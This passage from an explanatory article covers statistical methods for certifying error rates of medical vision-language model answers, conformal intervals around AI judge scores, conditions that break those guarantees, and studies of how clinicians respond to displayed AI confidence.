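| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 18% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5% |

In the worked example, 20% of the answers rated 5 were wrong, but the data only support an upper bound of 33% on the true error rate. More labels bring the bound closer to the observed rate but never below it. A limit of 20% can be certified with 40 accepted answers only if at most three are wrong.

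Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With five thresholds, each gets 1%, and the bound for 8 errors in 40 rises from 33% to 39%.

### What 1,000 local labels can certify

*Adapt or Calibrate?* applies this approach, under the name Learn-then-Test, to five open vision-language models. The questions came from SLAKE (2,094 questions), GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions covering many kinds of medical imaging) and PathVQA (6,111 questions). The researchers used half of each dataset to represent a hospital's labeled cases and tested on the other half. They tried 100 thresholds and required each to accept at least 30 labeled answers. They kept the threshold that accepted the most answers among those whose bound stayed within the limit.

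They compared using all the labels to set the threshold with using half to set it and half to retrain BICR, the source of the confidence score. BICR is a small network that reads the model's internal activations and had previously been trained only on everyday photographs. The table shows the share of SLAKE test answers that each model could release with 1,000 labels and an error limit of 20%, averaged over five random draws of the labels.

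| Model | Accuracy | Accepted, all labels for the threshold | Accepted, half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

Using some of the labels for retraining can lower the share of answers a model releases. With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B could release 48.7% of its answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% after retraining, which left too few labels for certification. On PathVQA, setting the threshold alone certified no answers for any model, even with 2,500 labels, while retraining with the same number let Qwen3-VL-8B release up to 30.7%.

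When all five models shared one threshold, asking each model to rate its answer from 0 to 100 certified no answers on any dataset. Asking whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "yes" as the rating certified 9.9% of answers on SLAKE. For InternVL3.5-14B alone, this second method certified 47.8%, so a simple follow-up question can be useful with a strong model if token probabilities are available.

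Stricter error limits mostly could not be certified. With a 10% limit and 1,000 labels, the best average share of answers accepted on SLAKE was 26.9%, and in some draws no answers could be accepted. With a 5% limit, no answers could be accepted from any model. This is partly because certifying a 5% limit with 100 thresholds and the study's slightly stricter bound would take at least 168 accepted answers without an error, compared with 59 for one threshold fixed in advance.

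The bound is worth using despite this drawback, because thresholds chosen without it often exceed the error limit. When the researchers picked the most permissive threshold with an observed error rate of at most 20%, the error rate on the test half was above 20% in 409 of 778 cases. Certified thresholds exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 cases, with an error rate of 20.3%. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, exceeded it in 12 of 28 cases, with an error rate of 72.3% in the worst one.

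A limit on the overall error rate treats all errors as equally serious. On SLAKE, the question types with the greatest potential for harm made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those that BICR would accept. When the researchers counted the most harmful errors nine times as heavily as the least harmful, the share of the weighted workload that BICR could release fell from 34.6% to 19.9%, even with an ideal threshold. On GMAI-MMBench, this share rose because the models were best at some of the most consequential questions. A language model drafted the harm categories and no clinician validated them, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

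A rating can also certify answers without depending on the image. On SLAKE, with one threshold for all five models, a simple classifier that used only the question certified 13.3% of answers, about twice as many as BICR did before retraining. It had learned which kinds of question the models usually get right. The error limit can hold on average for such a score, but the score can't identify the individual patients whose X-rays lead the models to get those questions wrong.

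### An interval around a judge's score

When answers are graded rather than marked right or wrong, conformal prediction can put an interval around the judge's score. In the simplest version, people grade a set of answers, and a program measures the gap between each human grade and the grade predicted from the judge's output. With 99 labeled answers and a target of 90%, the program takes the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 1.5 points, a new answer with a predicted grade of 3.4 gets an interval from 1.9 to 4.9. In the long run, at least 90% of these intervals should contain the human grade.

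*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three vision-language judges, though not on medical images. The study mainly used a more flexible version that uses the probabilities of the judge's five possible scores and can give some answers wider intervals than others.

On 5,717 answers to 14 kinds of visual task, the intervals for the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B met the 90% target but were 3.05 points wide on average. The scale spans only 4 points, so a typical interval rules out very little. The average width ranged from 2.08 points for judging the look of images to 3.50 for reading infographics. On a set of image captions graded by several people each, the same judge's intervals were only 0.68 points wide. The captions were an easier task with cleaner grades, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference narrowed the intervals.

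A judge with wide intervals can still be useful for ranking. LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores correlated best with human grades on questions about charts (0.507), but the intervals there were 3.08 points wide. Such scores could be used to decide which answers a doctor should check first, but any one score is too imprecise to justify skipping the check.

The intervals are built to cover a human grade, which may be wrong. Suppose the graders tended to overlook small pneumothoraxes and gave a 5 to answers that missed them. An interval from 4 to 5 for a wrong "no" would then count as a success. More labels from the same graders would make the interval more precise but would not correct this error. The labels used to certify an error rate can also be wrong, although in *Adapt or Calibrate?* the automatic grader tended to reject correct answers, which makes the certified rates conservative.

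The 90% guarantee is also an average over all answers. For answers that people graded 1, coverage was 88.9%, and LLaVA-Critic-7B scored them 1.73 points too high on average. If a system releases only answers whose whole interval lies at 4 or above, that selection may leave fewer than 90% of the released answers' intervals containing the human grade. An interval also adds little for a yes/no question, because the answer is either right or wrong. Certifying the error rate of the released answers more directly addresses whether to accept an answer.

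### What breaks the guarantee

Both methods assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the labeled cases and the new ones come from the same source, so that nothing but chance determined which cases got labels. Several ordinary changes can break this:

- **A new scanner.** The images look different, and the model may make more mistakes at the same level of confidence.
- **A different patient group.** At the second hospital in the earlier example, where cases were harder, an answer with a 5 was right 64% of the time instead of 80%. Releasing the 5s would mean an error rate of 36%.
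- **A new model version.** A certificate applies to one model and one source of confidence. An update can change the answers, the scores or both.
- **A new prompt.** Rewording the rubric or changing the scale can change which answers reach the threshold.

A less obvious problem is that SLAKE's 2,094 questions concern only 180 images, and every image appeared in both halves of the data. The guarantees in the table above therefore cover new questions about the same images, but a hospital needs guarantees for new patients. The researchers repeated the analysis for new images, with one threshold for all five models. The share of answers that retrained BICR could release fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and none of the methods without retraining could certify anything.

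A hospital won't notice a broken guarantee if doctors check only the withheld answers, because the extra errors are among the released ones. Doctors would also have to check a random sample of released answers. If the true error rate is 20%, a sample of 40 will contain 13 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so 13 errors would be a reasonable point to stop and recertify. If the error rate had risen to 36%, doctors would find at least 13 errors roughly three quarters of the time.

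### What clinicians do with a displayed number

A system can show its confidence to a clinician instead of deciding by itself whether to accept an answer. Evidence that this improves decisions is limited, and none of the three experiments below tested a language model's confidence in its own answer about an image.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. An image classifier that was 81% accurate gave suggestions, first without probabilities and later with them. When the top probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted and agreed with the suggestion less, and took longer, than when they saw no number. This reaction is sensible, but it didn't clearly improve their diagnoses.

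The paper reports that high confidence from the classifier made the clinicians slightly less accurate, and suggests that they relied on it too much. But the numbers look wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). The two effects had nearly equal standard errors for trust, agreement and time, so it would be odd for only the smaller drop in accuracy to be significant. If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, the results would make sense, and the significant finding would be that accuracy fell when the classifier was unsure. That could be because those images were harder. All the clinicians also saw the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

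In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists read MRI scans before and after seeing a machine-learning model's output score. Their combined correct readings rose from 61 to 64 out of 84, too small a change to show a benefit. On the readings where the radiologists were initially unsure, the model was right 76% of the time and they were right 61% of the time, although this difference could also be due to chance. After seeing the score, they were right on 63% of the readings where they remained unsure, so they apparently made little use of it.

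Wrong risk estimates can badly mislead inexperienced readers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description came with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a short interpretation. Half of the estimates shown to each group were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

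| Residents | Correct management, accurate estimate | Correct management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For malignant cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. They somewhat distrusted the wrong estimates, giving them a median trust rating of 3 out of 5, but often followed them anyway. The advanced residents' median rating was 1. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether accurate estimates helped anyone. The estimates also measured cancer risk rather than confidence in an answer, and the written interpretation next to them may have caused part of the effect.
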